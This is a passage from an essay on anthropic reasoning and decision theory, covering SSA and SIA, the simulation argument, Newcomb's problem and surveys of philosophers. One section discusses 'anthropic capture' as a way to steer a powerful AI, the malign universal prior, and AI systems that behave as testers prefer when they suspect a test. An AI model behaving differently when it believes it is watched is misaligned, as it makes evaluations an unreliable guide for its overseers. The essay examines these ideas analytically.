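SIA has no such problem, because r does not appear in its formula. In *better and worse ways of stating SIA*, a critic of Carlsmith's presentation argues that the formula is incomplete. To find the probability that today is Monday, Beauty also has to assume that she is equally likely to be any of the people in her situation. To the critic, this assumption looks a lot like SSA with a narrower reference class. That makes SIA less simple than it seemed, but it doesn't bring back the choice about chimpanzees.

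Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, claim that followers of SSA can stop worrying about the reference class too. Their method, Full Indexical Conditioning, multiplies the probability that someone with all your characteristics exists by the probability that a random draw from the reference class would then pick you. They imagine Alice, who was born in Wales and knows nothing about the populations of Wales and the United States. Each Welsh person has some tiny chance ε of having exactly Alice's name, birthday, memories and so on. The probability of Alice's evidence is then:

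(Welsh population × ε) × 1 ÷ (Welsh population + US population)

Since ε doesn't depend on the populations, this is proportional to the Welsh share of the total. If Alice initially treated every possible share as equally likely, her credence that Wales is the bigger country rises from 1/2 to 3/4.

If the reference class includes all of the United Kingdom and North America, the formula gives the Welsh share of this larger total, which equals the UK's share of the total multiplied by the Welsh share of the UK. Brewer and colleagues conclude that a larger class only describes the same evidence using different quantities, and that the choice makes no substantive difference as long as the class is large enough for the question. They offer intuitive arguments for this and leave the formal theory to a later paper.

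Much depends on this condition. In the case of the million onlookers, they could reply that the original class was too small, but then you need a way to know when to stop enlarging it. Their method also gives the same answers as SSA in the original numbered rooms, so it doesn't avoid the reasoning behind the Doomsday argument. They grant that, by the same reasoning, your being a conscious human best supports the hypothesis that you are the only conscious being, though they call the evidence weak. Carlsmith lists this pull towards solipsism among his objections to SSA.

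### Adam, Eve and the untossed coin

Bostrom also tested SSA with a thought experiment about Adam and Eve, the first two people. They know that if they have a child, billions of people will descend from them. Adam is tired of hunting, so they firmly resolve to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past their cave this morning. On an ordinary morning, the chance of such a deer appearing is one in 10,000.

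Suppose that having a child would lead to two billion people in total. If the deer comes, Adam and Eve are the only people ever to exist, and Adam was certain to be one of the first two. If it doesn't come, his chance of being one of the first two was one in a billion. Under SSA, he should therefore favour the deer's arrival by about 100,000 to 1, so he can stay in bed and wait for it.

Bostrom defends SSA by separating what Adam should believe from what would happen. Someone outside the reference class who knew the same facts would put the probability of a deer coming at one in 10,000. Bostrom thinks that if a real Adam had tried this, almost certainly no deer would have come, and his reasonable belief would have been wrong. Similarly, if a dungeon has 90 blue cells and 10 red ones, every prisoner should bet that his own cell is blue, and ten of them will lose. The first two humans are about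 as unusual as people can be, so it is unfair to judge a principle by how well it works for them.

This answers the charge that Adam has magical powers, but there is still a problem with what he is supposed to expect. Carlsmith imagines that you are the only person in existence, and that God is about to toss a fair coin and create a million more people if it lands tails. Under SSA, you should be almost certain that it will land heads. Lewis accepted a milder form of this when he said that Beauty, on learning that it is Monday, should be 2/3 confident of heads. Carlsmith thinks near certainty about a fair coin that nobody has tossed is worse than the Presumptuous Philosopher's certainty about the universe. That seems right, since physicists sometimes have indirect evidence about the size of the universe, but it is hard to see what evidence you could have about the coin.

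Bostrom adds a version that people might one day carry out. A stable world government resolves to greatly increase the number of humans who will ever live if a dangerous gamma-ray burst occurs. Under SSA, it can then expect that the burst won't happen. Bostrom notes that non-causal decision theories would recommend the plan if the burst is bad enough, because adopting it is evidence against the burst. Under CDT, the answer depends on what counts as causation. On one view, the government should do whatever it initially guesses it will do.

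### An AI with many copies

Exact copies of people exist only in thought experiments, but software is easy to copy. Suppose a company will run one instance of an AI if a product fails and 1,000 if it succeeds, and that success and failure are equally likely. An instance has just started and has seen no sales figures. Under SIA, it should favour success by 1,000 to 1, while under SSA, with only its own instances in the reference class, it should consider success and failure equally likely. Someone who controls how many instances run can therefore change what a follower of SIA believes without showing it new data about the product. The SIA belief is reasonable in the sense that most instances that hold it across many such launches will be right, but in every launch that fails, the only instance will be wrong.

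An AI's instances might also be in a simulation. In the simulation argument, Bostrom (2003), in *Are We Living in a Computer Simulation?*, concludes that at least one of these claims is true:

1. Almost no civilizations at our stage survive to become technologically mature.
2. Almost no mature civilizations use much of their resources to simulate people like their ancestors.
3. Almost everyone with experiences like ours is in a simulation.

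Bostrom estimates that simulating all of human mental history would take up to 10³⁶ operations, and that a computer with the mass of a planet could do about 10⁴² per second, enough to run a million such histories every second. Suppose that only one civilization in 1,000 ever runs simulations, but that each of these runs a million. If civilizations have similar populations, there are then 1,000 simulated people for every unsimulated one. He argues that if the third claim is true, we should be almost certain that we are in a simulation, since nothing in our experience indicates that we are among the unsimulated minority.

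Critics object that he trusts science selectively. The simulations he has in mind save computing power by faking distant stars, but our evidence that the stars are real is at least as good as our evidence about planet-sized computers. And if we are in a simulation, we have never seen the computers that run it.

Carlsmith avoids these objections with a version that needs no estimates of computing power. He argues only that you can't be confident both that nearly everyone in your position is in a simulation and that you are not. If you have 20% credence that there are 999,999 simulated people like you for every unsimulated one, your credence that this is true and you are unsimulated can be at most one in five million. You can still believe that there are few simulations.

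How many simulations there are is the kind of question on which SSA and SIA disagree. Suppose an AI considers two worlds equally likely. In the quiet world, it runs once, for real. In the busy world, it also runs once for real, but others run 999 simulations of it that it can't tell apart from the real thing. If it knew that it was in the busy world, it would be 99.9% sure that it was in a simulation under either principle. It doesn't know, so its credence depends on whom it counts:

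| Principle and reference class | Credence that it is in a simulation |
|---|---|
| SIA | 99.8% |
| SSA, counting only this AI's instances | 50% |
| SSA, also counting 1,000 other AIs that exist in both worlds | 99.7% |
| SSA, also counting a million simulators who exist only in the busy world | 0.1% |

All four rows use the same evidence. Under SIA, the busy world is 1,000 times as likely as the quiet one because it contains 1,000 instances instead of one. The figure in the last row is so low because an observer in the busy world would almost certainly have been one of the simulators.

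*Algorithmic idealism* (2024) denies that counting is the right method. It holds that what matters is what a universal method of inductive inference would predict from your present state, however many simulations contain that state. An updateless AI could do without the credence, as Beauty can, but it would still have to decide how much to care about what happens inside simulations, which is roughly the same as choosing between the rows of the table.

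### Who could steer a reasoner like this

Someone who runs a simulation can reward or punish whoever is inside it. An AI that thinks it might be in one has a reason to behave as its simulators would like, even if it is running in the real world. Bostrom calls this anthropic capture and has discussed it as a way to control a powerful AI.

Suppose the AI loses one unit by obeying the presumed simulators if it is in the real world, and gains g units by obeying them if it is in a simulation. If its credence in being in a simulation is p, it should obey when p × g is greater than 1 − p. If p is 99.8%, a reward of about 0.002 units is enough. At 50%, the reward has to exceed one unit, and at 0.1% it has to exceed 999. The reward needed to steer the AI thus depends on which row of the table it accepts.

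Several things could weaken the effect. The AI has to guess what its simulators want, and different simulators might want opposite things, and then their rewards would partly cancel. An AI that cares only about the unsimulated world would have no interest in rewards inside a simulation. Developers who hoped to use anthropic capture would also need the AI to imagine simulators who share their wishes.

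A similar uncertainty arises when people test AI systems in artificial settings. A system that suspects it is being tested may act as it expects the testers to prefer, which makes its behaviour a poorer guide to what it would do elsewhere. Ordinary clues could raise this suspicion without any theory of anthropics.

### Intruders in the universal prior

In 2016, Christiano described a related danger for a reasoner that follows an apparently ideal rule of prediction. The rule uses the Solomonoff prior, also called the universal prior, to predict data such as camera readings, much as UDT can use it to weigh possible universes. The prior gives a program of L bits a weight of 2 to the power of −L, so a program ten bits shorter than another has 1,024 times the weight. To predict what comes next, the reasoner discards the programs that don't match the data so far and combines the predictions of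 the rest according to their weights.

Christiano argued that this prior may be "malign". Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, gives a fuller version, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Some short programs compute whole universes, and intelligent beings evolve in some of them.
2. These beings may work out that people in other universes use the universal prior to make important decisions, and may want to influence those decisions.
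3. They arrange the part of their own universe that the program reads out as its output. At first they copy the data that the user has already seen, so that the program isn't discarded. When a decision depends on the next prediction, they change the output to suit themselves.
4. An honest program has to compute the user's universe and also specify where in it the camera is, which takes extra bits. The beings can concentrate on data that important decisions depend on, so their program may be shorter.
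5. If it is, the beings largely control what the user predicts.

They never touch the user's universe. The user gives them influence by taking their program seriously as an explanation of the data.

No real system can use the universal prior exactly, so the argument matters mainly for ideal reasoners and whatever approximates them. Even for ideal reasoners, people dispute whether this is an attack. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), Cole Wyeth explains why he used to doubt it. He thought that if the best method of prediction takes seriously that you may be in a simulation whose operators will interfere, then you should too, and nothing is wrong with the prior. He has since partly changed his mind. His earlier objection is strongest if the universal prior is the right standard. Someone who finds the beings' influence absurd could take that as a reason to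 doubt the standard, just as many people reject SIA because of the philosopher and her house.

The blogger nostalgebraist raises a different difficulty in *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*. Using the prior means running every program in it, including the one that contains the scheming beings, so they have less computing power than the person they are trying to fool. Yet they have to understand the prior well enough to control its output. One reply to the post is that nearly every problem can be solved by many algorithms, some far more efficient than others, so the beings need only a better algorithm than the person's. This shows that they could succeed with less computing power, but not that they would find such an algorithm or be numerous enough to matter.

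A commenter on Wyeth's post thinks this is mostly a problem for decision theory. The beings gain only if the user would act on their predictions, so a user who firmly refuses to be steered gives them no reason to try. This is the updateless response to threats, and it could work against anthropic capture too. Another commenter asked how such a user forms her picture of the decision she faces. If it comes from the universal prior, the beings may have influenced it before she decides whether to refuse.

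## Tests of theories that assume the answer

Hugh's copies now have several theories of choice and two principles for counting observers. To choose between them, the copies need a standard that does not already favour one. People have proposed judging theories by how rich their followers get, whether those followers avoid a sure loss, whether a theory would advise you to go on following it, how accurate the resulting credences are, and how well its advice fits our judgments about particular cases. Working out the details of each test tends to reopen the original dispute, even though the tests all sound neutral.

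### Who ends up richer

One-boxers have long teased two-boxers by asking, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" In *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (2024), Weatherson quotes a more careful version by Ahmed and the philosopher Huw Price. They argue that one-boxers make more on average and everyone can see this in advance, so CDT recommends an option that foreseeably does worse.

In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), David Lewis defended two-boxers by arguing that "we never were given any choice about whether to have a million". The box that could have held the million was already empty when they chose. In his view, one-boxers are rich because the predictor reserved the million for people who would choose irrationally.

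Suppose 100 people of each kind play against a predictor that is right 90% of the time, the accuracy that Gallow, in *Riches and Rationality*, uses:

| | Opaque box is full | Opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| **100 one-boxers** | 90 people get $1,000,000 | 10 people get $0 |
| **100 two-boxers** | 10 people get $1,001,000 | 90 people get $1,000 |

In Newcomb's problem, defenders of one-boxing group people by what they chose, and those who took one box average $900,000 while those who took both average $101,000. Defenders of two-boxing group people by what the boxes contained, and within each group those who took both boxes always have $1,000 more. To say which grouping matters, you already have to know whether an act should get credit for money that it indicates but does not cause.

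Lewis concluded, with regret, that one-boxers do not have to admit that a good enough predictor could make rational people poor, whatever rationality turns out to be. Such a predictor would fill the opaque box only if it expected you to make the choice that EDT calls irrational, and it would convince you of this. If that choice is one-boxing, then one-boxing becomes a sign of a million dollars, and EDT recommends it. If it is two-boxing, EDT recommends two-boxing for the same reason. If EDT ranks the two equally, neither is irrational, so the box is always empty and taking both is better by $1,000. Each case contradicts itself, so the game is impossible. Lewis called the dispute a standoff, because one-boxers can consistently go on treating their riches as a sign of good sense.

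His proof also shows why those riches should not persuade anyone else. As Wells notes in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (2019), the average return that one-boxers cite is the expected value that EDT maximizes. In a single choice like this one, EDT could not have failed the test, so passing it is no evidence for EDT.

### Giving everyone the same chances

Wells imagines a game in which an observer who is nearly always right puts $1 million in the opaque box if you have blue eyes. Each month, blue-eyed Blue takes one box and makes $1 million, while green-eyed Green takes both and makes $1,000. Blue is richer but passes up an extra $1,000 every month. Wells thinks that one-boxers in Newcomb's problem are like Blue, except that the predictor looks for some property of their brains.

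But in the eye-colour game you know your own eye colour, so taking one box tells you nothing about it, and even EDT recommends taking both. In Newcomb's problem, you don't know what the predictor found. The eye-colour game therefore shows that wealth is sometimes a bad sign of rationality, but not that Newcomb's problem is such a case.

Wells proposes that a comparison between people is fair only if their circumstances do not differ systematically in ways outside their control. He means causal control, which one-boxers could dispute. He avoids this difficulty by using a coin toss to set each person's circumstances. If the coin lands heads, a box contains a $6,000 cheque, and if it lands tails, the box contains a $4,000 bill. You can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for the same box.

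A predictor has already guessed whether you will pay, and then set a light:

- If the box holds the cheque and it expects you to take the box for free, the light is on.
- If the box holds the bill and it expects you to pay, the light is off.
- Otherwise, it tosses another coin to set the light.

You can look at the light for nothing, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

Suppose the predictor is never wrong and the light is on. If you pay for the box, the predictor expected you to, so the box must hold the cheque, and you gain $3,000 for certain. If you take it for free, there is a 1/3 chance that it holds the bill, so you expect to gain about $2,667. Under EDT, you should therefore pay. If the light is off, you expect to lose about $3,667 by paying and are certain to lose $4,000 by taking the box for free, so under EDT you should pay again. An evidential decision theorist can foresee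 that she will pay in either case. Before looking, she thinks paying for the box is a waste, so she spends $2,000 to avoid seeing the light. She loses an average of $1,000 a month, while a causal decision theorist keeps her money and gains an average of $1,000.

Ahmed replies that the two women are not in the same situation, because each knows which theory she will follow after seeing the light. Weatherson answers that one-boxers and two-boxers also have different beliefs in Newcomb's problem, since one-boxers expect a full box and two-boxers an empty one. If that difference makes the comparison unfair, the original argument against two-boxers is unfair too. This seems right, though it shows only that neither side can use the argument from riches, not that CDT is correct.

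Weatherson's own game has no such difference in beliefs. You see a fair coin land and say "up" or "down". A demon then guesses how it landed, after correctly predicting your whole plan for heads and for tails. If the demon learns nothing from your word, it guesses at random. Your payoffs are:

| | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, you say "up" | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, you say "down" | 0 | 0 |
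| Tails, you say "up" | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, you say "down" | 0 | 44 |

On heads, everyone says "up". On tails, an evidential decision theorist says "down", because she expects 44 from it and only 34 from "up", which would leave the demon guessing at random. The demon can then infer from her answer how the coin landed, so she gets 40 on heads and 44 on tails, an average of 42. Someone who follows Gallow's version of CDT says "up" on tails as well, so the demon has to guess at random, and the four possible payoffs average 127.

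EDT would come out ahead if the prize were below 60 instead of 400. But that prize is available only on heads, when both theories give the same advice. Choosing between them by average riches therefore relies on a number that doesn't affect either theory's advice where they disagree. Weatherson concludes that followers of EDT can't coherently use the argument from riches. He leaves open whether followers of theories like FDT can use it, since those theories don't evaluate each choice only by what can still happen.

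Gallow looks for a connection between riches and rationality that a two-boxer could accept. In his dialogue, Chloe first suggests asking how much the other option would have earned if the boxes had stayed the same. This works for Newcomb's problem but condemns every option in a game with two doors, where $100 is probably behind the door you don't choose. She then lets people randomize, but to hold the odds fixed while changing someone's strategy, she has to suppose the predictor is worse at predicting the new strategy. She settles on comparing how much people's choices add to their fortunes, by which measure two-boxing adds $1,000 and one-boxing loses $1,000.

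Chloe's final standard also recommends an envelope worth $10 on average to those who take it over one that holds a guaranteed $20. Her one-boxing friend finds this silly. Chloe answers that those who take the $20 usually leave $100 in the other envelope. The standard is consistent, but it counts only money that the choice causes the chooser to get, so only someone who already accepted CDT would adopt it.

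### Losing money on purpose

A causal decision theorist needn't be embarrassed that someone with a fuller box in Newcomb's problem got more money. Giving away her own money would be worse, and *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) constructs a case in which she does.

A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and you can buy one or neither. Yesterday she put $3 in each box that she predicted you would not buy, and her predictions are right 75% of the time. Whichever box you buy has a 25% chance of holding the money, so it is worth 75 cents on average, and under EDT you buy neither.

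Under CDT, you estimate how likely each box is to be full without treating your purchase as evidence. The seller can't have expected you to buy both, so at least one is full. You must then think that one of them has at least a 50% chance of holding $3, which makes it worth at least $1.50, so you buy it. Once you have paid, you agree with the seller that it is worth 75 cents.

To make the loss certain, Oesterheld and Conitzer have the seller approach you on Monday, after she has made her prediction, and offer to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. On Monday you expect, as an outsider would, that buying on Tuesday would lose you 25 cents on average, so you pay. You could have kept the 20 cents by refusing both offers.

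The seller needs hardly any skill at predicting you. If she were right only 55% of the time, she could put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. You would still value one of them at $1.05 or more, and lose about 5 cents on average by buying it. Most people are at least that predictable. By late 2020, an online program that plays rock-paper-scissors had reportedly won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds against humans. Tossing a coin would help if the seller couldn't foresee the result, but she could watch for coin tosses and empty both boxes when she saw one.

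Another defence is to revise CDT so that you always follow the plan you would have committed to before your first decision. This stops you from paying on Monday, but it has odd effects elsewhere. Suppose you decide on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans your brain on Friday, and you face Newcomb's problem on Saturday. You take one box, because you would have committed to that on Thursday. Without the peppermint decision, your first decision would come after the scan, and you would take both boxes. Oesterheld and Conitzer also consider a buyer who uses several probability estimates at once and judges each box by the worst of them. This repair seems more promising, because she turns down both boxes for sale and still takes both in Newcomb's problem.

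The single sale does not give a neutral reason to reject CDT, because the 25-cent loss is an evidential expectation, and the two sides disagree about which expectations should guide choice. The Monday version avoids this problem because both sides agree that losing 20 cents is worse than losing nothing. But it assumes that a person's choices on the two days should be judged together.

Ahmed made the same assumption in a case against CDT called Newcomb Insurance. First, you take one box or two. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque one holds $100 if the predictor expected you to take only that. Then you bet on whether the prediction was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. The combined results are:

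| Your plan | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Two boxes, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Two boxes, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

You are almost sure the prediction is right, so you will bet "right" whatever you do first. But changing both choices would have left you $50 better off in either column. Ahmed argues that two-boxers use this same reasoning against one-boxers, so they can't ignore it here.

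In the post *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, Schwarz answers that you never control both choices at once. When you choose the boxes, your later bet is like another person's act, and the fact that two prisoners who both defect could have done better together doesn't show that either reasoned badly. He accepts that on his preferred version of CDT, the best plan can differ from the best individual choices.

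This is a reasonable defence, but the woman who paid not to see the light could also use it. She too controlled only her present choice, and protected herself from a later one she expected to regret. Wells replies that a causal decision theorist is no more able to bind herself and still makes money. That is true in his game, but in Oesterheld and Conitzer's game the causal decision theorist pays to protect herself from a later choice.

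### Advising yourself to stay as you are

A person might hope for a decision theory that always recommends following itself, but neither CDT nor EDT does. A causal decision theorist would commit herself to taking one box if she could do so before the predictor scanned her brain. An evidential decision theorist goes wrong if she can look inside the opaque box before choosing. She would take both boxes after looking, whatever she saw, so looking is evidence that the box is empty. Wells calculates that she would pay up to $799,000 not to look if the predictor is 90% accurate.

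Defenders of each theory can point to an event that explains the change of mind. After the scan, a causal decision theorist can no longer influence what is in the box, and once an evidential decision theorist has looked inside, her choice gives her no more evidence about it. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept these explanations but find no such event between Monday and Tuesday in their game. The causal decision theorist's change of mind there seems to come only from treating a present choice differently from a future one, which is harder to defend.

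A theory that recommends against itself isn't always at fault. The post *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* imagines a demon who scans people's brains and tortures anyone who exceeds a minimal level of rationality. Any sensible theory would tell you to become less rational, but that is more a result of the demon's rule than a flaw in the theory. Two-boxers think Newcomb's predictor is like this demon because it rewards a type of person, while one-boxers think it responds to the choice itself. Whether a theory can be excused for recommending against itself in Newcomb's problem therefore depends on which view of the predictor you hold.

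Self-endorsement can't show that a theory is right, because a rule whose only instruction is to keep following it would always endorse itself.

### Accuracy for whom

The principles for counting observers recommend credences, so we can ask which principle brings people closest to the truth. Briggs showed that Sleeping Beauty's best credence depends on whether you add up her errors or average them, and the same is true when the errors belong to separate people.

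Take the coin that creates either 10 people or 1,000, in numbered rooms. Suppose that everyone who hasn't seen her number has the same credence c that the world is small. Her error is (1 − c)² if it is small and c² if it is large. If you want the lowest expected total error, you minimize

½ × 10 × (1 − c)² + ½ × 1,000 × c²

This is lowest when c is 10/1,010, or about 1%, which is SIA's answer. If you average the errors within each world first, the numbers of people cancel:

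½ × (1 − c)² + ½ × c²

This is lowest when c is 1/2, which is SSA's answer with everyone in the reference class.

The same pattern holds once people see their numbers. Each world has exactly one person numbered 7, so if you add up errors, her best credence in the small world is 1/2, which matches SIA. If you average errors over everyone in a world, hers has a weight of 1/10 in the small world and 1/1000 in the large one, so her best credence in the small world is 100/101, or about 99%, which matches SSA. Averaging also requires deciding whom to average over, so it shares SSA's problem of choosing a reference class.

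Number 7 might say that she cares only about being right herself, not about totals or averages. But to work out which credence is likely to be most accurate for her, she needs the probability that she is in the small world, which is what she was trying to find. With this way of measuring error, whatever credence she starts from will seem most accurate to her, so she will pass the test no matter what she believes if she runs it with her own credence. If she uses an outsider's credence instead, the outsider has to decide how much each person's error counts.

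Accuracy still matters. Someone who wakes to find she is number 7 and is then 99% sure that her number is 12 is inaccurate by any scoring rule.

### Judging by cases, and "winning"

Many people who use these tests describe them as a way to find out which theory wins. *Winning isn't enough* (Clifton and DiGiovanni, 2024) argues that, on any precise meaning, winning gives very little guidance. Avoiding choices that are certain to be worse than others rules out few beliefs, because people can do this and still start from wildly different priors. A method that does best in the long run helps only if you get many attempts and can see the results, and some important choices come only once. A method that worked in the past is worth trusting only if whatever made it work still applies. For example, gut feelings may be good for judging people but bad for picking stocks, and you need some prior understanding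 of both to know that.

Clifton and DiGiovanni also reject the idea that a rule is better because it recommends what already seemed right. They argue that if acts are good because of their consequences, recommending a particular act can't in itself make a rule rational. They would rely on principles that people accept because "our philosophical conscience can't deny them", such as Occam's razor, which favours simpler hypotheses.

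One commenter complained that nobody claims that avoiding sure losses settles everything, and that the post quoted no one who did. Another defended the appeal to winning in Newcomb's problem, arguing that the usual payoff table includes outcomes that can't happen and that a theory should consider which outcomes are possible. This is a strong point if the predictor is perfect, since nobody then takes both boxes and finds the million. But with the 90% predictor, some people do, and a one-boxer must go back to comparing average payoffs.

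A better objection is that conscience includes judgments about cases as well as principles. Someone who trusts her conscience about Occam's razor has no obvious reason to distrust its judgment that paying $2,000 to avoid seeing a light is foolish. Carlsmith's account of philosophical method uses both kinds of judgment, adjusting each to fit the other. Clifton and DiGiovanni could reply that a judgment about an act is often a hidden guess about its consequences, and that such guesses are unreliable in strange cases. That is a reason to give these judgments less weight in games with demons, but not to ignore them.

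Judgments about cases have a different weakness, because they can conflict with each other. Carlsmith is drawn to two-boxing when he thinks about the boxes in the attic, and to cooperating when he thinks about his copy. Schwarz is drawn much more strongly to two-boxing than to cooperating. Each can make his judgments fit a theory by giving some of them up, but they would give up different ones.

### Useless tests and weak ones

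A test that assumes a contested theory is useless if that theory could not have failed it. Examples are the average wealth of one-boxers and an accuracy score that counts people exactly as the principle being tested does. The test is only weak if the theory could have failed it but its defenders would have had some excuse. For example, an agent who pays to restrain her future self loses money by her own count, so she can't object that the test uses her opponent's way of counting. At most, she can object that it holds her responsible for more than her present choice.

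Ordinary cases give firmer results. Without the predictor and the light, a player in Wells's game can take a box for free or pay $3,000 for it, and followers of a theory that recommended paying would lose an average of $2,000 a month. CDT, EDT and FDT all recommend taking it for free. Cases like this rule out many bad theories, but the theories that careful people still defend have already passed them.

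Someone who compares whole plans in advance does well in all the sequential games. She refuses the seller on both days, takes Wells's box for free and says "up" to Weatherson's demon. This counts in favour of choosing policies, and it doesn't depend on any judgment about Newcomb's problem. But these games all measure success from before the first move, which is also when a planner compares her plans, and the same planner pays Omega after the coin has landed tails. A copy of Hugh who favours CDT can agree that the planner would leave these games with more money and still ask why he should now care how things looked before he learned what he knows.

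## Whether more deliberation would bring agreement

Even without a neutral test, Hugh could ask what people conclude after thinking hard about these puzzles. If nearly everyone who studied Newcomb's problem came to favour the same choice, he would have some reason to expect his copies to favour it too. Surveys and experiments show roughly what people conclude, but it is much harder to learn why from them.

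### What philosophers answer

David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed philosophers in 2009 and 2020 for PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical writing. They asked "Newcomb's problem: one box or two boxes?" without describing the case. Respondents could accept an answer or lean towards it, and the published figures combine the two. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 1,785 philosophers completed the 2020 survey, but 714 skipped this question or did not know the problem well enough to answer. Of the remaining 1,071, 31% favoured one box and 39% two. The others were undecided or gave a different kind of answer.

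The LessWrong post *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* gives the 2009 figures for undergraduates and faculty. These percentages look lower because they include people who skipped the question. Another LessWrong post, *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, breaks down the later answers by specialism and type of department. The last column below leaves out everyone who did not pick a side, so the groups are easier to compare.

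| Group | Number | One box | Two boxes | Two-boxers among those who picked a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy undergraduates, 2009 | 217 | 18% | 16% | 47% |
| Philosophy faculty, 2009 | 931 | 21% | 31% | 60% |
| Faculty at comparable departments, 2020 | 470 | 28% | 43% | 61% |
| All philosophers, 2020 | 1,071 | 31% | 39% | 56% |
| Decision theorists, 2020 | 48 | 21% | 73% | 78% |

The 2020 survey reached far more departments than the 2009 one, but at departments like those in the first survey, the balance of opinion hardly moved in eleven years. Decision theorists favour two boxes more strongly than other faculty do, as the 31 specialists in the 2009 survey also did. With a sample of only 48 decision theorists, the true share of two-boxers could easily be ten points higher or lower, but chance alone is unlikely to explain so wide a gap.

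The question about Sleeping Beauty came with a one-line summary: "woken once if heads, woken twice if tails, credence in heads on waking?" Only 429 philosophers answered it, while 702 skipped it or did not know the problem. Of those who answered, 28% chose one third, 19% chose one half and 40% were undecided. Among the 13 decision theorists who answered at the comparable departments, seven chose one third, one chose one half, two preferred another view and three were undecided. If two of the seven had chosen one half instead, the lead would have been only five to three, so this is weak evidence. The preference for one third does fit the specialists' answers on Newcomb's problem, since causal decision theory with a credence of one third was the combination that survived all the bets offered to Beauty. But the figures do not show whether the same people hold both views.

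### What everyone else answers

*A survey of polls on Newcomb's problem* summarizes all the polls that Caspar Oesterheld and Johannes Treutlein could find. In these polls, professional philosophers lean towards two boxes and most other groups lean towards one. The polls with the most respondents came closest to an even split, and two surveys of LessWrong readers produced very large majorities for one box. According to a review of the book *Newcomb's Problem*, Nozick's friends and students divided almost evenly in 1969, and each half thought the other was being silly.

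These people may not all have been answering the same question. One commenter on the collection suspected that many of them understood it as "do you think you can fool the predictor?" Another replied that this can't explain the decision theorists' answers, since they mostly take both boxes even though they know the case rules out fooling the predictor.

*The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reports two experiments in which participants imagined a game show host offering them $1,000. A machine that has never been wrong has already put $1 million in their bank account if it predicted they would refuse, so refusing is one-boxing. The researchers excluded everyone who failed an attention or comprehension check, about 71% of participants in each experiment. In the first, 84 of the remaining 99 refused the money. In the second, 61 of the remaining 92 took it.

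Three things changed between the experiments. The second description added that the machine collects its information before the show, the comprehension questions also covered what happens when the machine is wrong, and the participants came from a different recruitment site. The researchers think many one-boxers tacitly treat such a strong correlation as causal, as if refusing the money put the million in the account, and that asking about wrong predictions weakens this assumption. A one-boxer could answer that the new questions push people towards two boxes by drawing attention to outcomes that have never occurred in two million predictions. Because all three changes happened together, the experiments can't show which mattered.

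The researchers also asked participants to imagine waking up the next day with no memory of what they did, and to say which choice they would rather learn they had made. A causal decision theorist who takes the money should hope to learn that she refused it, because then she is almost certainly rich. But 56 of the 61 two-boxers in the second experiment hoped to learn that they had taken it. They made the same choice as most decision theorists without drawing the distinction that is supposed to justify it, between what causes a good outcome and what is only evidence of one.

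Reading the arguments does not seem to push people to two boxes either. In 1974, after *Scientific American* published an article with an argument for each side, 483 of the 652 readers who wrote in said they would take one box. They were not a random sample, and nobody had asked them for their choice before they read the article.

### Why experts might differ from everyone else

Decision theorists may take both boxes more often because they understand the problem better. They know that the choice does not cause the prediction, and they have worked through the replies to the dominance argument. Their answers therefore deserve more weight than those of someone who thinks that taking one box causes the money to be in it. But about a fifth of the specialists take one box, so people can understand the problem and still give either answer.

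The gap could also arise without anyone changing their mind. Suppose that 100 students split evenly on Newcomb's problem, and that 30% of the two-boxers but only 10% of the one-boxers go on to specialize in decision theory, perhaps because the field's standard arguments appeal more to two-boxers. The specialists would then be 15 two-boxers and five one-boxers, so 75% would take both boxes, close to the share in the 2020 survey.

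People's answers seem to be related to their broader outlook. The specialists surveyed in 2009 were more likely than other faculty to be atheists and to think that the mind is physical. A commenter on the 2020 results found that one-boxers outnumbered two-boxers by 112 to 100 among philosophers who favour virtue ethics, although virtue ethics includes no claims about predictors.

Shared teaching could also explain the gap between experts and beginners. If most decision theorists take two boxes, their students will be taught the dominance argument as correct and the case for one box as a mistake. *Newcomb University*, a satirical dialogue, imagines a campus where children and first-year students never put their fingers in certain electrical outlets, but graduates of a course in advanced causal decision theory do and get shocked. Two-boxers would say this repeats the argument from riches. But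 the dialogue makes a fair point about surveys, because a field that taught its members a mistake would also show a large gap between experts and beginners.

Researchers could separate these explanations by asking students for their answers before and after a course, with some students assigned at random to a teacher who takes one box and others to a teacher who takes two. None of the surveys did this. The closest evidence is PhilPapers' separate comparison of philosophers who took part in both 2009 and 2020. Newcomb's problem is not among their ten largest shifts, the smallest of which was about three percentage points. These are net figures, so switches in opposite directions cancel out, and most of these philosophers probably did not spend the eleven years thinking about the problem.

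### What a thousand copies are worth

HCH would give Hugh far more thinking time than any of these people had, but all of the thinking would be Hugh's. Suppose he asks N copies of himself how confident they are that two-boxing is right and averages their answers. Careful people answer this question differently, so a single answer has some variance σ². Part of this variance comes from who the person is, including their education and hunches, and the rest comes from the occasion, such as which argument they happened to think of first. If r is the fraction of the variance that comes from the person, then r is also the correlation between the answers of any two copies of that person.

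The variance of an average is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by N². There are N variances of σ² and N(N − 1) covariances of rσ², so:

variance of the average = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)rσ²] ÷ N² = σ² × (r + (1 − r)/N)

With 1,000 copies and r = 0.5, the last bracket is 0.5005. Two unrelated people would give 0.5, so the copies are worth about two independent opinions. However many copies Hugh adds, they can't be worth more than 1/r independent opinions, which is 2 here, about 1.1 if r is 0.9, and 10 if r is 0.1.

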